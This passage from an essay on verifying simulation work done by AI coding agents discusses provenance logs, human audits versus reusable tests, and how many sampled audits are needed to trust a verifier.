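| Who found and fixed each fault? | A dated log that names the person or agent |

Nguyen's project shows why agents should keep these records as they work. The development log recorded the fixes but not who had proposed them, so the division of credit is based partly on Nguyen's memory. The session transcripts were also gone from the computer by the time of the audit, so no one could work out what the agent had cost.

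People checking a simulation need to see more than the final plots. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent received human feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because people could not trace what they saw back to the fault in the code. Progress resumed when they could see the code.

Long logs create another problem because someone has to find the relevant line. The survey also cites tests from 2025 in which leading models identified the step that caused a multi-agent failure only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user should not assume that another model can do the audit.

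### Auditing the verdict or writing the tests

Grosso and colleagues argue that as analyses become more complex, verifying an agent's workflow becomes as hard as writing it by hand. They offer no measurements, and nobody appears to have timed this kind of verification for simulations.

Whether people should write tests or audit the agents' verdict must depend partly on how often the tests can be reused. Suppose the tests take T hours to write and r hours to interpret for each simulation, while an audit takes A hours per simulation. Writing tests takes less time overall once there are more than T/(A − r) simulations. With invented values of eight hours for T, a quarter of an hour for r and two hours for A, tests save time from the fifth simulation. An audit is then better for a single run, and tests are better for a family of similar ones. Tests also take little time to repeat after a repair,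 whereas an auditor has to look at the changed code again.

Tests and audits also find different faults. Checking the two-site energy at U = −4, for example, will reveal a wrong sign of U regardless of what the agents conclude, but it won't reveal a wrong trap depth or an unwanted default. To find those, someone has to compare the settings the simulation actually used with the request.

A person can sensibly specify the intended system and a few exact results before the agents begin, and afterwards read only the settings, the defaults and any new constants. In CLAX-PT, a list of new constants would have shown Nguyen α immediately, but it would not have revealed the unsuitable design. To catch that kind of problem, Nguyen recommends calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have revealed it around session 30 instead of session 56.

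Auditing a random sample of accepted simulations can also show how far to trust a verifier, but strong assurance takes many hours. If an auditor checks 30 and finds no errors, almost 10% of all accepted simulations could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong would take about 300 audits without an error, or 600 hours at two hours each.
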